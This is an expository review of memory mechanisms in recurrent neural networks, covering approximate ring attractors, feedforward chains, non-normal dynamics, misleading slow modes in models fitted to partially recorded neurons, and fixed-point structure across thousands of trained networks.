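| Inhibition w | Eigenvalues where x₁ = x₂ | Fixed points | D after 10 time units | D after 500 time units |
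|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 and −1.99 | One stable point | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0 and −2 | The whole segment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 and −2.01 | A saddle between two stable points | 0.55 | 1.00 |

With w = 0.99, the difference between the units decays with a time constant of 100. With w = 1.01, it grows until one unit silences the other. Mathematicians call a system structurally unstable when arbitrarily small changes to its rule can qualitatively alter its long-term behaviour. The eigenvalue moves by only 0.01, but a line attractor requires it to be exactly 0, so a low condition number does not prevent the change.

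Ságodi and colleagues calculate that a small random change to all four entries of the weight matrix produces a single stable point with probability ¾ and three fixed points with probability ¼. Some changes preserve a line of fixed points, but a random change has zero probability of doing so. Still, the three networks in the table are hard to tell apart after 10 time units, and most of the paper's argument depends on this similarity over short periods.

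### Why the ring survives

A curve of fixed points is normally hyperbolic if, at every point on it, the eigenvalues for directions off the curve have real parts at least some fixed distance from zero. If the curve is an attractor, these real parts are all negative. The definition also extends to slow curves without a continuum of fixed points, where states must approach the curve faster than they converge or separate along it.

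The persistent manifold theorem is the result by Fenichel that also explained the slow curve in the decision network. Suppose a smooth system has a closed, bounded, normally hyperbolic curve of fixed points, and someone makes a sufficiently small change to its rule. The changed system then has a curve of the same shape close to the old one, and a state on the new curve stays on it. If the old curve attracted nearby states, the new one does too. The state can now drift along the curve, but the speed of this drift shrinks in proportion to the change. (The two-unit network isn't smooth, because of the max function, but the paper cites a version of the theorem that covers it.)

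If the drift along a ring changes direction anywhere, the ring normally has equal numbers of stable and unstable fixed points, which alternate. If the drift never stops, the state travels around the ring forever, and the ring is a limit cycle.

Ságodi and colleagues found both forms in existing models of ring attractors. In a six-neuron model of the fly's heading circuit, they added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights. This reduced the continuum to between 2 and 12 fixed points. The number depended on the pattern of the noise but not on its size over the range they tried. Another model has a perfect ring only in the limit of infinitely many units. Finite versions had 4, 8 or 12 fixed points or a limit cycle, still arranged in a ring. In very small versions, the ring disappeared and only a slow plane remained, so the change from an infinite network to a very small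 one was evidently too large for the theorem to apply.

### Drift speed and the size of the error

If no state on the ring moves faster than v, none can travel further than vt in time t. This gives the paper's bound on memory error:

average error after time t ≤ t × maximum drift speed

For the two-unit network with w = 0.99, D changes by at most about 0.01 per time unit. The bound is therefore 0.1 after 10 time units, and the actual error, averaged over starting positions, is about 0.05. After 500 time units the bound is 5, which is useless because D can't change by more than about 1.

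The bound uses the speed instead of the eigenvalue, and the two can lead to quite different conclusions about memory. In the one-unit ReLU network described earlier, for example, the state can drift steadily even though the eigenvalue suggests perfect memory.

Conversely, a ring can keep an angle well even when its eigenvalues suggest that it forgets. Suppose the drift at angle θ is −(a/n) sin(nθ) radians per step, which gives n evenly spaced stable points. The slope of the drift at each stable point is −a. With a = 0.01, the time constant is about 100 steps for any n.

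| Stable points | Fastest drift per step | Bound after 256 steps | Largest error in the long run | Average error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57° | 147° | 180° | 90° |
| 4 | 0.14° | 37° | 45° | 22.5° |
| 20 | 0.03° | 7° | 9° | 4.5° |

On the ring with 20 stable points, the stored angle never drifts by more than 9 degrees, even though the time constant suggests that all three rings would lose most of the angle within a few hundred steps. The time constant describes how fast the state approaches the nearest stable point, and on this ring one is always close by.

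### Rings in trained networks

Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks. In the first, the network receives an angular velocity that varies smoothly over 256 steps and has to output the sine and cosine of the accumulated angle. In the second, modeled on an eye-movement experiment, the network sees a target on a circle, waits 50 to 400 steps and then reports where it was. They used vanilla networks with ReLU, tanh or rectified tanh units, as well as GRUs and LSTMs, with 64, 128 or 256 units, or half as many for the LSTMs. They trained ten networks for each architecture and size, and added noise to the state during training.

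To find the ring, they ran each network without noise for 16 times the length of the task and kept the states where the speed had fallen below a thousandth of its maximum on that trajectory. They fitted a closed curve to these states and looked for places where the flow along it reversed. A reversal is better evidence of a fixed point than low speed, because a continuous flow along a curve can't change direction without stopping somewhere. But this test requires an accurate curve, and near some saddles the computed flow seemed to point slightly off it.

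Most of the networks had a ring of alternating stable points and saddles, though the number of points varied widely between networks. A less common solution used limit cycles. In one network trained on the eye-movement task, the state keeps circling on one of several small loops arranged around a ring, and each loop represents roughly one remembered angle. An unstable complex pair of eigenvalues in such a network would correctly suggest that the state oscillates, but the remembered angle would stay roughly constant.

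For one example network from each task, the paper shows the Jacobian's eigenvalues at points along the ring. The largest real part fluctuates around zero and stays clearly above the second largest. We should expect the fluctuation around zero on any slow ring, because the leading eigenvalue along a gently bending slow curve is roughly the slope of the drift speed, as it was in the decision network. The drift speed has to return to its starting value over a full turn, so its slope averages zero. An average near zero therefore isn't evidence of good memory. The size of the fluctuations and the number of sign changes are more informative.

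For the velocity task, Ságodi and colleagues compared the networks' memory errors at the trained duration and in the long run, excluding networks with a normalized error above 1%. After 256 steps, the average angular error was below the bound. This has to be true for any state on the ring, so the result mainly confirms that the network stores the angle on the fitted ring. In the long run, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, so networks with similar errors at 256 steps could have very different long-run errors. On a limit cycle that runs around the whole ring, the largest error is always 180 degrees.

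The GRUs and LSTMs gave similar results. Networks trained to track two angles at once had a slow torus, the two-dimensional equivalent of the ring.

### How small is "sufficiently small"?

The theorem doesn't specify how large a change the ring can survive. It's tempting to estimate this from the gap between the leading eigenvalue and the rest, but the estimate can be far too generous when the Jacobian is non-normal. Take a stored value y and two fast variables:

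ẏ = 0

ż₁ = −z₁ + 100z₂

ż₂ = −2z₂

Every state with z₁ = z₂ = 0 is a fixed point, and the eigenvalues there are 0, −1 and −2. Adding a term ez₁ to the last equation changes the product of the two fast eigenvalues to 2 − 100e, so one of them reaches zero at e = 0.02, and for larger e the line of fixed points repels nearby states. Without the coupling of 100, a linear change to the two fast equations would need a size of at least 1 to bring either eigenvalue to zero. Both systems have the same gap between the zero eigenvalue and the fast ones, but the uncoupled system can withstand a change fifty times larger.

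Non-normality can also amplify the drift while the curve still attracts nearby states, and a small kick off the curve can shift the stored value by far more than the size of the kick. The drift bound doesn't cover these shifts because it applies only to states that start on the curve.

An example from Ságodi and colleagues, who don't discuss non-normality, shows that good eigenvalues at a few fixed points can be misleading. They built 10-unit tanh networks with a method that lets the designer choose fixed points and their eigenvalues in advance. They chose three points on a ring and gave them an eigenvalue of −20 in the directions off the ring, which should mean rapid attraction. Perturbations of length 0.01 within the plane of the ring died out, but perturbations of only 0.00001 out of that plane typically sent the state away from the ring, probably because some points between the chosen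 ones don't attract. Normal hyperbolicity has to hold along the whole curve, so checking it only at the fixed points is not enough.

The noise in training is better evidence that the trained rings attract. Its standard deviation was 0.1 per unit, so a network had to correct sizeable perturbations throughout each trial. The noise doesn't test how much the weights can change, though. Ságodi and colleagues altered the weights of the theoretical models but not of the trained networks, where the same experiment would have measured this tolerance directly.

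They also prove a converse to the theorem. If the drift on an attracting, normally hyperbolic ring never exceeds some speed η, changing the rule by at most η can cancel the drift and make the ring a continuous attractor. The original theorem also requires the change to have small derivatives, so low drift speed alone doesn't show that it applies. For example, a drift of 0.001 sin(1,000θ) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope ranges from −1 to 1, and at its steepest matches the decay rate of a single unit in the two-unit network.

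### A ring with one stable point

Marraffa and colleagues examined one memory network in more detail, a 256-unit network that Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo had trained on many tasks. In one task, the network receives a direction, stores it for a while and outputs it when a cue switches off. Driscoll and colleagues described the slow points in this memory period as a ring attractor.

Marraffa and colleagues found a fixed point with two unstable directions and used their spectral submanifold method to fit the surface that leads away from it. The ring lies on this surface and has only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. Two orbits, called heteroclinic orbits, leave the ring's unstable point in opposite directions and meet at the stable one, closing the loop. At the stable point, the two slowest eigenvalues are −0.0496 and −5.0213, so nearby states approach the ring about a hundred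 times faster than they move along it. A small change to the weights should shift the two points and deform the orbits without breaking the loop.

In the long run this network loses the angle, because every state on the ring except the unstable point converges to the same stable point. The paper gives good evidence for the surface and the attracting ring, but the exact number of fixed points is less certain. The unstable point came from a cubic polynomial model of the flow. A cubic flow in two dimensions can have at most nine isolated fixed points, so the model couldn't have reproduced a ring with 20 stable points even if the network had one. But simulated trajectories of the full network, started around a circle, converged to the one stable point, which supports the count.

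### Networks with divisive normalization

In many parts of the cortex, each neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of a pool of neurons, an operation called divisive normalization. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) built this operation into a recurrent network and trained the network on the same two tasks.

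On the eye-movement task, most of the fixed points were marginal, neither clearly stable nor clearly unstable along the ring. The eigenvalue moduli clustered near 0 and near 1, with none in between. A continuous attractor would produce nearly this pattern, but isolated fixed points with very slow drift between them could look the same.

The gap was less clear in the velocity task, where eigenvalues of intermediate size partly filled it, and saddles often outnumbered stable points. This is odd because an attracting ring must have equal numbers of saddles and stable points if every fixed point is clearly stable or clearly unstable. The search may have classified some weakly stable points as marginal, or parts of the ring may not attract.

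Gu and colleagues also found complex pairs near the unit circle in these networks and interpret them as the rotation needed to integrate velocity. A ring attractor doesn't need such pairs, because the eigenvalue along the ring is real and the input pushes the state around the ring. A complex pair with modulus near 1 adds two more directions in which displacements fade slowly, so the ring is less clearly separated from the rest of the dynamics.

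As a control, they replaced division with subtraction. On the velocity task, the subtractive networks had a similar distribution of eigenvalue moduli, but a much larger share of their fixed points were stable. A histogram of moduli would not have revealed this difference. The extra stable points were also useful, because they limited the error in the stored angle over long periods, whereas the angle in the normalization networks wandered at random.

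The comparison with gated networks is harder to interpret. About 90% of the normalization networks formed a reliable ring on the velocity task, but fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs did, and neither gated architecture learned the eye-movement task. Ságodi and colleagues, however, found slow rings in trained GRUs and LSTMs. They analysed only networks that had learned the task well, which may explain some of the disagreement, but differences in training or in the definition of a reliable ring could explain as much.

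### Whether to keep the name

Ságodi et al. and Marraffa et al. largely agree on the dynamics. Both describe an attracting ring with slow flow along it, and both use Fenichel's theorem to explain why such rings are common. They disagree about what to call this structure. Ságodi et al. want to keep the term "approximate continuous attractor", because networks with different numbers of fixed points behave almost like an ideal continuous attractor during a trial. Marraffa et al. argue that a continuum of fixed points is too fragile to be the real explanation, and prefer to name the exact structure, which here is a loop of heteroclinic orbits.

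The idealization seems more useful for claims about many networks over the duration they were trained on, because the ring recurs across architectures and seeds while the number of fixed points on it varies. Marraffa and colleagues suggest that the heteroclinic loop is the mechanism common to all recurrent networks trained on short-term memory, but they analysed one such network, and the small limit cycles in the eye-movement network are a counterexample.

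The exact structure matters for claims about times beyond the trained duration, because the long-run error depends on the number of stable points. Even for shorter times, "approximate" is too vague without a number, since it could describe both a ring that loses the angle halfway through a trial and one that keeps it for a thousand trials. Anyone who uses the term should also give the maximum drift speed and the trial length.

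Not every memory has to lie near a continuous attractor. The argument by Ságodi and colleagues requires the network's activity to correspond smoothly and nearly one-to-one to the stored value, and they point out that effectively feedforward networks don't meet this condition.

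## Feedforward chains: long memory without a slow eigenvalue

A network can retain an input for a long time without any slow mode. In a feedforward chain, the signal passes through a sequence of units or patterns of activity, each active only briefly. The chain's eigenvalues show only fast decay. *Memory without Feedback in a Neural Network* (Goldman, 2009) proposed this as a mechanism for short-term memory, which earlier work had suggested required positive feedback.

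### How a chain outlasts its units

Put D units in a row. In continuous time, each unit decays with time constant τ and receives the activity of the unit before it, while the first unit receives the input u:

τż₁ = −z₁ + u

τżₖ = −zₖ + zₖ₋₁

The connectivity matrix W has ones just below the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so all its eigenvalues are 0. With the decay included, every eigenvalue of the Jacobian is −1/τ. By the usual interpretation, the network retains no information for longer than a few multiples of τ.

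Now give the first unit a brief pulse of size 1 and measure time in multiples of τ. Unit k responds with

zₖ(t) = e⁻ᵗ tᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)!

which peaks at t = k − 1. The summed activity of all D units is

e⁻ᵗ (1 + t + t²/2! + … + tᴰ⁻¹/(D−1)!)

The bracket contains the first D terms of the Taylor series for eᵗ. Until t gets close to D, these terms make up almost all of eᵗ, so the sum stays close to 1. For a chain of 100 units, the memory lasts about 100 time constants and then ends quite suddenly.

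| Time since the pulse, in multiples of τ | Left in one unit without a chain | Left in the sum over 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 100% |
| 80 | essentially 0 | 98% |
| 100 | essentially 0 | 49% |
| 120 | essentially 0 | 3% |

No single slow mode behaves like this. To keep 98% of the pulse for 80τ, a decaying mode would need a time constant of more than 4,000τ, and it would still hold about 97% at 120τ. With continuous input, the sum is the total input over roughly the last 100τ, so the chain works as an integrator with a limited window.

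Each link in the chain can be a pattern of activity spread over the whole network instead of a single unit. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, the connectivity QWQᵀ passes a signal from one such pattern to the next. Most pairs of units may then be connected in both directions, so the wiring looks recurrent. The Schur decomposition can reveal the chain. It writes any square matrix as P(Λ + T)P*, where P has orthonormal columns, Λ is diagonal and contains the eigenvalues, and T has nonzero entries only on one side of the diagonal. T contains the feedforward connections between patterns. It is zero for a normal matrix, and changing it doesn't change the eigenvalues.

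### Fragile eigenvalues and a robust memory

Adding a weak connection of strength e from the last unit of the chain back to the first changes the eigenvalues of W to the D-th roots of e, which lie on a circle of radius e^(1/D). For 100 units, a connection of strength 0.000027 gives a radius of 0.9. The slowest time constant of the Jacobian rises from τ to 10τ, although the connection feeds back only about 0.003% of the signal that reaches the end of the chain. The memory still lasts about 100τ, so neither time constant is a good estimate of its duration.

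Rounding alone can have a similar effect. If a matrix Q spreads the chain over 100 units, an effective error of 10⁻¹⁶ would produce eigenvalues with modulus around 0.7 instead of 0. This is an exception to the earlier argument that computed eigenvalues of a known network are usually accurate.

Feedforward chains are also supposed to tolerate badly tuned weights better than line attractors do, but this depends on whether the weights are too small or too large. If every weight is 1% too small, both kinds of network lose about 55% of a stored pulse over 80τ. If every weight is 1% too large, activity in a line attractor grows exponentially without limit, while in a chain of 100 units it grows less than threefold before the signal reaches the end and disappears.

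### Noise and the limits of a slow mode

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, asked how much a noisy network can remember. Take a linear network in discrete time that receives one signal s through an input vector v of length 1, with independent noise of variance 1 in every unit:

h(t) = Wh(t−1) + vs(t) + noise

They measure memory by Fisher information, which is high when a small change in an old input has a large effect on the present state compared with the noise. For an input k steps ago it is

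M(k) = (Wᵏv)ᵀ C⁻¹ (Wᵏv)

where C is the covariance of the accumulated noise. The sum of M(k) over all k is exactly 1 for every normal matrix that gives a stable network. For a non-normal matrix, it can be as large as N, the number of units.

In a network with a single mode, a slow eigenvalue doesn't increase the total memory, because the mode retains old noise as well as it retains old signals. If the eigenvalue is λ, the noise builds up to a variance of 1/(1 − λ²), so M(k) = λ²ᵏ(1 − λ²), which sums to 1 over all delays for any λ between 0 and 1. Raising λ to 0.99 makes the memory last longer but limits M(k) to 0.02 at every delay.

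In a chain whose connections all have weight α, the signal after k steps has size αᵏ and occupies one unit. The noise in that unit has come through the same links, so its variance is 1 + α² + … + α²ᵏ. Dividing the squared signal by this variance and summing over a chain of 100 units gives the following totals.

| Weight α | Total memory | Growth of the signal by the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.0 | shrinks to 0.6% |
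| 1 | 5.2 | unchanged |
| 1.05 | 12 | about 125-fold |

All three chains have only zero eigenvalues. According to Ganguli's lecture slides, as the chain gets longer, the total stays bounded for weights below 1, grows like log N at 1, and grows in proportion to N above 1. But a 125-fold increase would drive most real units into saturation. Ganguli and colleagues show that saturation limits the total to √N, or 10 for 100 units, and that reaching this limit requires spreading the signal over more and more units as it travels.

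### A model of five dimensions fitted to a chain

The argument so far assumes access to the whole network. Neuroscientists usually record a small fraction of a circuit's neurons, fit a model to the recordings and interpret the model's eigenvalues. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this procedure on simulated circuits whose dynamics they knew.

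They built two linear networks that integrate an input, one with a line attractor and one with a feedforward chain. In the chain, every link also had a direct connection to the last one, which kept the activity approximately low-dimensional and left all the eigenvalues of the connectivity at zero. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear latent model to each set of recordings. The models received the true input and described the recordings as a projection of a five-dimensional hidden dynamical system.

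Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both appeared to contain a line attractor. Qian and colleagues measured this with a line attractor score:

score = log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants of the fitted model. The score was above 6 for both models, so the slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. In the real chain, all the time constants are equal and the score is 0.

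The five-dimensional model could hardly have recovered the right mechanism. A chain of five units holds a signal for about five unit time constants, and after 20 time constants only about 0.002% of the signal remains. If the time constant of single units is fixed, a five-dimensional model can produce a longer memory only through a large eigenvalue.

### Why hidden neurons become a slow eigenvalue

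Qian and colleagues then replaced the known input with white noise in every unit, which allowed them to calculate the fitted connectivity exactly for unlimited recordings. The simplest case is to record only the last unit of a chain and fit a model with one unit, which has a single weight a from the unit to itself. The result is

a = covariance of the last two units / variance of the last unit

If the noise has unit strength and the last unit has variance V, this gives a = 1 − 1/(2V), so the fitted time constant is 2Vτ. Noise from every earlier unit reaches the last one, so V rises with the length of the chain.

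| Units in the chain | Fitted eigenvalue | Fitted time constant | True time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | τ | τ |
| 100 | 0.911 | 11τ | τ |
| 1,000 | 0.972 | 36τ | τ |
| 10,000 | 0.991 | 113τ | τ |

Qian and colleagues prove the general version, in which a fixed number of units at the end of the chain are recorded and the chain becomes infinitely long. The model recovers the connections among the recorded units correctly, but adds a connection of strength 1 from the earliest recorded unit to itself, which replaces all the input from the unrecorded units. The leading eigenvalue of the fitted connectivity therefore approaches 1, while the others approach 0. In simulations with 25 recorded units, the two longest time constants moved apart quickly once the chain exceeded a certain length.

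Partial recording doesn't always create slow modes. Qian and colleagues prove that for any normal connectivity, the real parts of the fitted eigenvalues stay within the range of the true ones, so the model can't overestimate the longest time constant. If the network is a symmetric line attractor whose slow direction is spread over many neurons, the model recovers the line attractor, but its time constant can be too short by a factor of up to about D/d when d of D neurons are recorded. With 5% of the neurons recorded, a true time constant of 1,000τ could be estimated as about 50τ. If all the other modes decay with time constant τ, the score would fall from 10 to a little under 6, still far above that of a network without a slow mode.

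The absence of a slow mode in a fitted model is fairly good evidence against a line attractor of this kind, but its presence is weak evidence for one.

### Slow modes where there is little memory

The chain does hold its input for a long time, so the model correctly indicates that something in the circuit is slow. For networks with low-rank connectivity, the model can be misleading even when the network has no long memory. The connectivity of these networks is a product MNᵀ of two narrow matrices with r columns each. In the example Qian and colleagues analyse, the columns of M are orthogonal to those of N, so all eigenvalues of the connectivity are zero, and a signal can pass from the N patterns to the M patterns but no further.

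Two units are again enough to show the problem. Let unit 2 excite unit 1 with weight 10, with no connection in the other direction, and drive both with white noise. The correlation of unit 1's activity with its own past falls to 4% after 5τ. Someone who records only unit 1 and fits the one-unit model gets a weight of 100/102, or 0.98, and a time constant of 51τ. The fitted model predicts a correlation of 91% at 5τ. It has a slow mode because the unrecorded unit 2 drives large, smooth fluctuations in unit 1.

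Comparing correlations at long delays would reveal the error in this small example. Checking how closely a model matches the recorded activity is a weaker test. Qian and colleagues fitted models to 5% of the neurons in larger low-rank networks. The models reproduced the activity almost perfectly, but the one fitted to a rank-2 network had a false line attractor, and the one fitted to a rank-3 network had a false plane attractor.

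With tanh units, the fitted model can even be unstable at the origin when the original network is stable there. The origin is an exact fixed point of these networks, and the Jacobian there is (W − I)/τ, so an eigenvalue of W with real part above 1 makes it unstable. Fitting a linear model avoids such eigenvalues because they would make the activity grow forever, but in a tanh model, saturation stops the growth. When Qian and colleagues fitted tanh models to a small share of the neurons in networks without such eigenvalues, some of the models had them, along with stable fixed points or limit cycles that the original networks lacked.

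They repeated the fits with three other training methods, using 5% or 10% of the neurons, and again found false limit cycles. Adding hidden units to stand in for the missing neurons didn't remove the problem in their tests. The error was in the fitted model's dynamics, so even eigenvalues computed to machine precision could misdescribe the original network.

The full Jacobian and the fitted model therefore mislead in opposite directions:

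| Circuit | How long it holds a signal | Full Jacobian | Model fitted to a few neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric line attractor | Indefinitely, or nearly so | One slow mode | One slow mode |
| Long feedforward chain | About D unit time constants | No slow mode | One slow mode |
| Low-rank amplifier with zero eigenvalues | A few unit time constants | No slow mode | One or more slow modes |

An analyst studying a task-trained network may overlook memory that depends on how the modes interact. Because the weights are available, the analyst can detect this memory by sending a pulse through the network or by computing how strongly successive powers of the discrete-time Jacobian stretch a displacement. With a data-constrained network, the analyst may instead infer persistent memory that the circuit does not have, and no further analysis of the fitted Jacobian can rule out this error.

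### The line attractor in the hypothalamus

The line attractor score comes from Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), who fitted a low-dimensional latent model to neural recordings from the hypothalamus and concluded that an approximate line attractor there encodes an aggressive state. They treated a score above 1 as a sign of such an attractor.

A threshold of 1 is lenient, since it requires only that the slowest mode last twice as long as the next. Time constants of 0.2 and 0.1 seconds would reach it, although neither could support a state that lasts for minutes. Two modes with time constants of 100 seconds each would score 0 despite their long memory. The score is also sensitive when the slowest mode's eigenvalue is close to 1, because each halving of its distance from 1 adds a point. Comparing the time constants with the duration of the behaviour is more informative than taking their ratio.

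The larger problem is that a chain with a true score of 0 can produce a fitted score above 6. Qian and colleagues also note that researchers commonly choose the smallest latent space that explains enough of the variance. For the two simulated integrators, that rule would select at most two dimensions, leaving a slow eigenvalue as the only available explanation. A slow input from another brain area could also appear as a slow mode of the recorded circuit if the model omits that input.

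The hypothalamic attractor may still be real. True line attractors also get high scores, and a literal chain becomes less plausible as the memory gets longer. If each stage had a time constant of 0.1 seconds, holding a signal for a minute would take about 600 stages. The fitted spectrum doesn't distinguish between the candidate mechanisms, and Qian and colleagues recommend perturbing the neurons directly.

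The result of such an experiment depends on which neurons are pushed. On a line attractor, a push along the slow direction should last, while pushes that don't excite the slow mode should fade quickly. In the chain with direct connections to its last link, a push to the first link lasts almost as long as activity takes to travel down the chain. A push to the last link alone fades with time constant τ, even though recordings would suggest that this link is the memory. The last link carries the running total, but that total depends on activity in the earlier links.

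Imprecise stimulation could make a chain look like a line attractor. If the experimenter excites all 100 links of a simple chain equally, about 80% of the summed activity remains after 20τ and about half after 50τ. To identify a line attractor, the experimenter would therefore need to show that the lasting activity depends on stimulating the direction that the model identifies as slow, and track the activity long enough to distinguish slow decay from steady loss off the end of a chain.

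Vinograd and colleagues (2024) have since begun to test the proposed attractor in the hypothalamus by perturbing neurons. This addresses the weakness of the fitted spectrum, because it measures how the circuit responds to activity that the experimenter created. Qian and colleagues left open how precisely the stimulation has to target the slow direction to rule out a feedforward integrator. Perturbations have already distinguished between models of monkey motor cortex. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues found that models with unconstrained weights didn't readily predict the response to optical stimulation, while models with low-rank weights captured the fast return of activity to a low-dimensional subspace.

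### How non-normal trained weights are

Chains are an extreme case, so it matters how close trained networks come to them. Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, measured the recurrent weights W of vanilla networks after training. They used the Henrici index,

d(W) = √(‖W‖²_F − Σ|λᵢ|²)

where ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. The index equals the overall size of T, the feedforward part of the Schur decomposition, and is 0 for a normal matrix.

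The networks started from either a scaled identity matrix or a random orthogonal matrix, both of which are normal. One task was to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 750, and the other was to recognize handwritten digits from pixels presented in scrambled order. The index rose above 0 in every network that learned its task. It isn't adjusted for network size, which was 100 units for the addition task and 25 for the digit task. The last two rows of the table are reference values calculated for comparison, not results of the study.

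| Recurrent weights | Addition, 100 units | Digits, 25 units |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from the identity | 2.33 | 1.01 |
| Trained from an orthogonal matrix | 2.74 | 2.72 |
| Untrained random matrix, spectral radius about 1 | about 7.1 | about 3.5 |
| Pure chain with weights of 1 | 9.9 | 4.9 |

Training therefore made the networks non-normal, but less so than an ordinary random matrix of the same size. 2.74 is 28% of the value for a pure chain and 2.72 is 56%, although the two numbers are nearly equal.

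To see whether the feedforward part formed a chain, Orhan and Pitkow sent a pulse into each network and sorted the units by when their activity peaked. Connections from earlier to later units were stronger on average than connections in the opposite direction, so the networks had a partial chain among many other connections. In an LSTM trained on text, the same analysis found a chain-like pattern in the weights that compute new contents for the memory, but not in the three sets that control the gates.

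They also started training from a chain. On a task that required copying ten symbols after a delay of about 490 steps, 46 of 462 such runs met the success criterion, and none of the runs that started from a normal matrix did. A pure chain of 100 units can't retain anything for 490 steps, so training must have added feedback to the networks that succeeded. A trained network can evidently combine feedforward and recurrent memory, in which case neither its eigenvalues nor its feedforward part alone fully describes the memory.

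Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, trained the parts of the Schur decomposition separately, with a penalty that kept the eigenvalues near modulus 1. On a copying task with a delay of 200 steps, the feedforward part was practically zero after training and the average modulus was about 1. On next-character prediction in English text, the network developed a substantial feedforward part, including a chain, and the average modulus fell to about 0.958. A mode with that modulus has a time constant of about 23 characters.

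On copying tasks, Kerg and colleagues obtained nearly normal weights, while Orhan and Pitkow succeeded only when they started from a chain. The studies used different delays, activation functions and training methods, so their results don't conflict, but they suggest that the task alone doesn't determine how non-normal a network becomes. Kerg and colleagues' design also favours normal solutions, because a second penalty shrinks the feedforward part.

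### From weight matrices to Jacobians

Sengupta and Friston (2018), in *How Robust are Deep Neural Networks?*, measured non-normality differently, dividing the size of WWᵀ − WᵀW by the size of W². They found values between 0.8 and 6 for the weights of vanilla networks, LSTMs and GRUs. The value of 6 comes from a GRU on a digit task where the GRUs classified only about a fifth of the images correctly. The networks also started from random weights, which are already non-normal, so the values don't show how much training contributed.

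Sengupta and Friston conclude from such values and from plots of the pseudospectrum that tiny changes to the weights could completely alter the eigenvalues. The plots are relevant evidence, but the single numbers are a poor guide to this risk. Changing one sign in the earlier matrix A shows why.

| Matrix | Henrici index | Measure used by Sengupta and Friston | Condition number of the eigenvalue 0.9 |
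|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 10; 0, 0.8] | 10 | 5.9 | 100 |
| [0.9, 10; 0, −0.8] | 10 | 73 | 6 |

The Henrici index is the same for both matrices, and the other measure is much higher for the matrix whose eigenvalue is less sensitive. Neither measure accounts for how far apart the eigenvalues are, which is the main difference between the two matrices.

All these measurements also concern weight matrices, whereas a fixed-point analysis uses the Jacobian. In a vanilla network the Jacobian is J = DW, where D contains the slopes of the units, so a chain in W may transmit very little at a given fixed point. If every unit has slope 0.9, a small signal falls to 0.003% of its size over 99 links of weight 1, and in a literal chain one fully saturated unit blocks it completely. The Jacobian of a gated network depends on several weight matrices and on the state of the gates, so the non-normality of one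 matrix is an even weaker guide to that of the Jacobian.

The earlier figures for the Continuous Thought Machine come from Jacobians at fixed points. The median largest singular value was about twenty times the median spectral radius. The two would be equal if the Jacobians were normal. This shows strong amplification over one step but not long memory, because a chain of two links can amplify a signal threefold and lose it on the next step.

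## Thousands of networks on the same tasks: what recurs across seeds and architectures

Most of the spectra described so far came from one trained network or a few that researchers had selected. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of networks on the same tasks to find out which properties recur when the seed, size or architecture changes. They found that the arrangement of fixed points recurs much more reliably than the shape of the activity. Later studies of other tasks found that networks trained on the same task can use several quite different mechanisms. Networks with the same arrangement of fixed points can also have different eigenvalues at those points.

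### 2,880 networks for each task

Maheswaranathan and colleagues combined four architectures (vanilla, Update Gate RNN, GRU and LSTM) with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. For each of the 96 resulting configurations, they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate, and then trained 30 networks from different seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

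The memory task is the three-bit task that Sussillo and Barak used. The integration task lasts 30 steps, and the network has to output the running total of whichever of two noisy signals a cue selects. The next section covers the third task, generating sine waves.

One way to compare the activity of two networks is to give both the same inputs, keep the main directions of variation in each, and find the linear combinations that correlate best between the two. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. But the measure can group networks that have little in common. On the integration task, a trained tanh network could be closer to an untrained network than to a trained ReLU network, although only the trained networks could do the task.

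### Turning fixed points into a graph

For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues also compared the networks' fixed points. They started each network 100 times at a small distance from each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it reached. From these runs they built a graph for each network, with fixed points as nodes and the share of runs going from one fixed point to another as edge weights. They used the outputs at the fixed points to put every graph's nodes in the same order, then measured the distances between the matrices of edge weights.

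By this measure, the networks were very similar across architectures and activation functions. A typical network has eight stable points, one for each combination of outputs, and saddles between them with one, two or three unstable directions. We would expect this if the network stored the three bits separately. Each bit needs two stable states with an unstable one between them, so three bits give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points. Of these, 8 are stable, 12 have one unstable direction, 6 have two and 1 has three.

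It makes sense that this structure is robust, because the task requires eight lasting states and a small change to the weights moves a hyperbolic fixed point without destroying it.

However, the graph omits most of what an eigenvalue describes. At a saddle with one unstable direction, about half the runs will go each way, whatever the unstable eigenvalue is. A displacement takes about 94 steps to grow a hundredfold with an eigenvalue of 1.05 and about 11 with 1.5, but the graph has the same edges in both cases. The graph doesn't show condition numbers either, so a stable point with the earlier matrix [0.9, 10; 0, 0.8] as its Jacobian would look the same as one with diag(0.9, 0.8).

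Every run that started near a stable point returned to it, which gives a little indirect evidence about non-normality. If the Jacobian there amplified small displacements enormously before they decayed, some runs would probably have ended at a different memory. How much amplification this rules out depends on how close to the stable point the runs started.

### The networks that dropped out

The comparison works only for networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those that didn't have the most common number. These made up less than 10% of the 2,880 networks, but that could be as many as 287, and a mechanism that appeared in one network in twenty could have been excluded entirely. The agreement among the remaining networks is still informative, because networks with the same number of fixed points could have had different transitions between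 them. But the study can't show that every successful network has the same structure.

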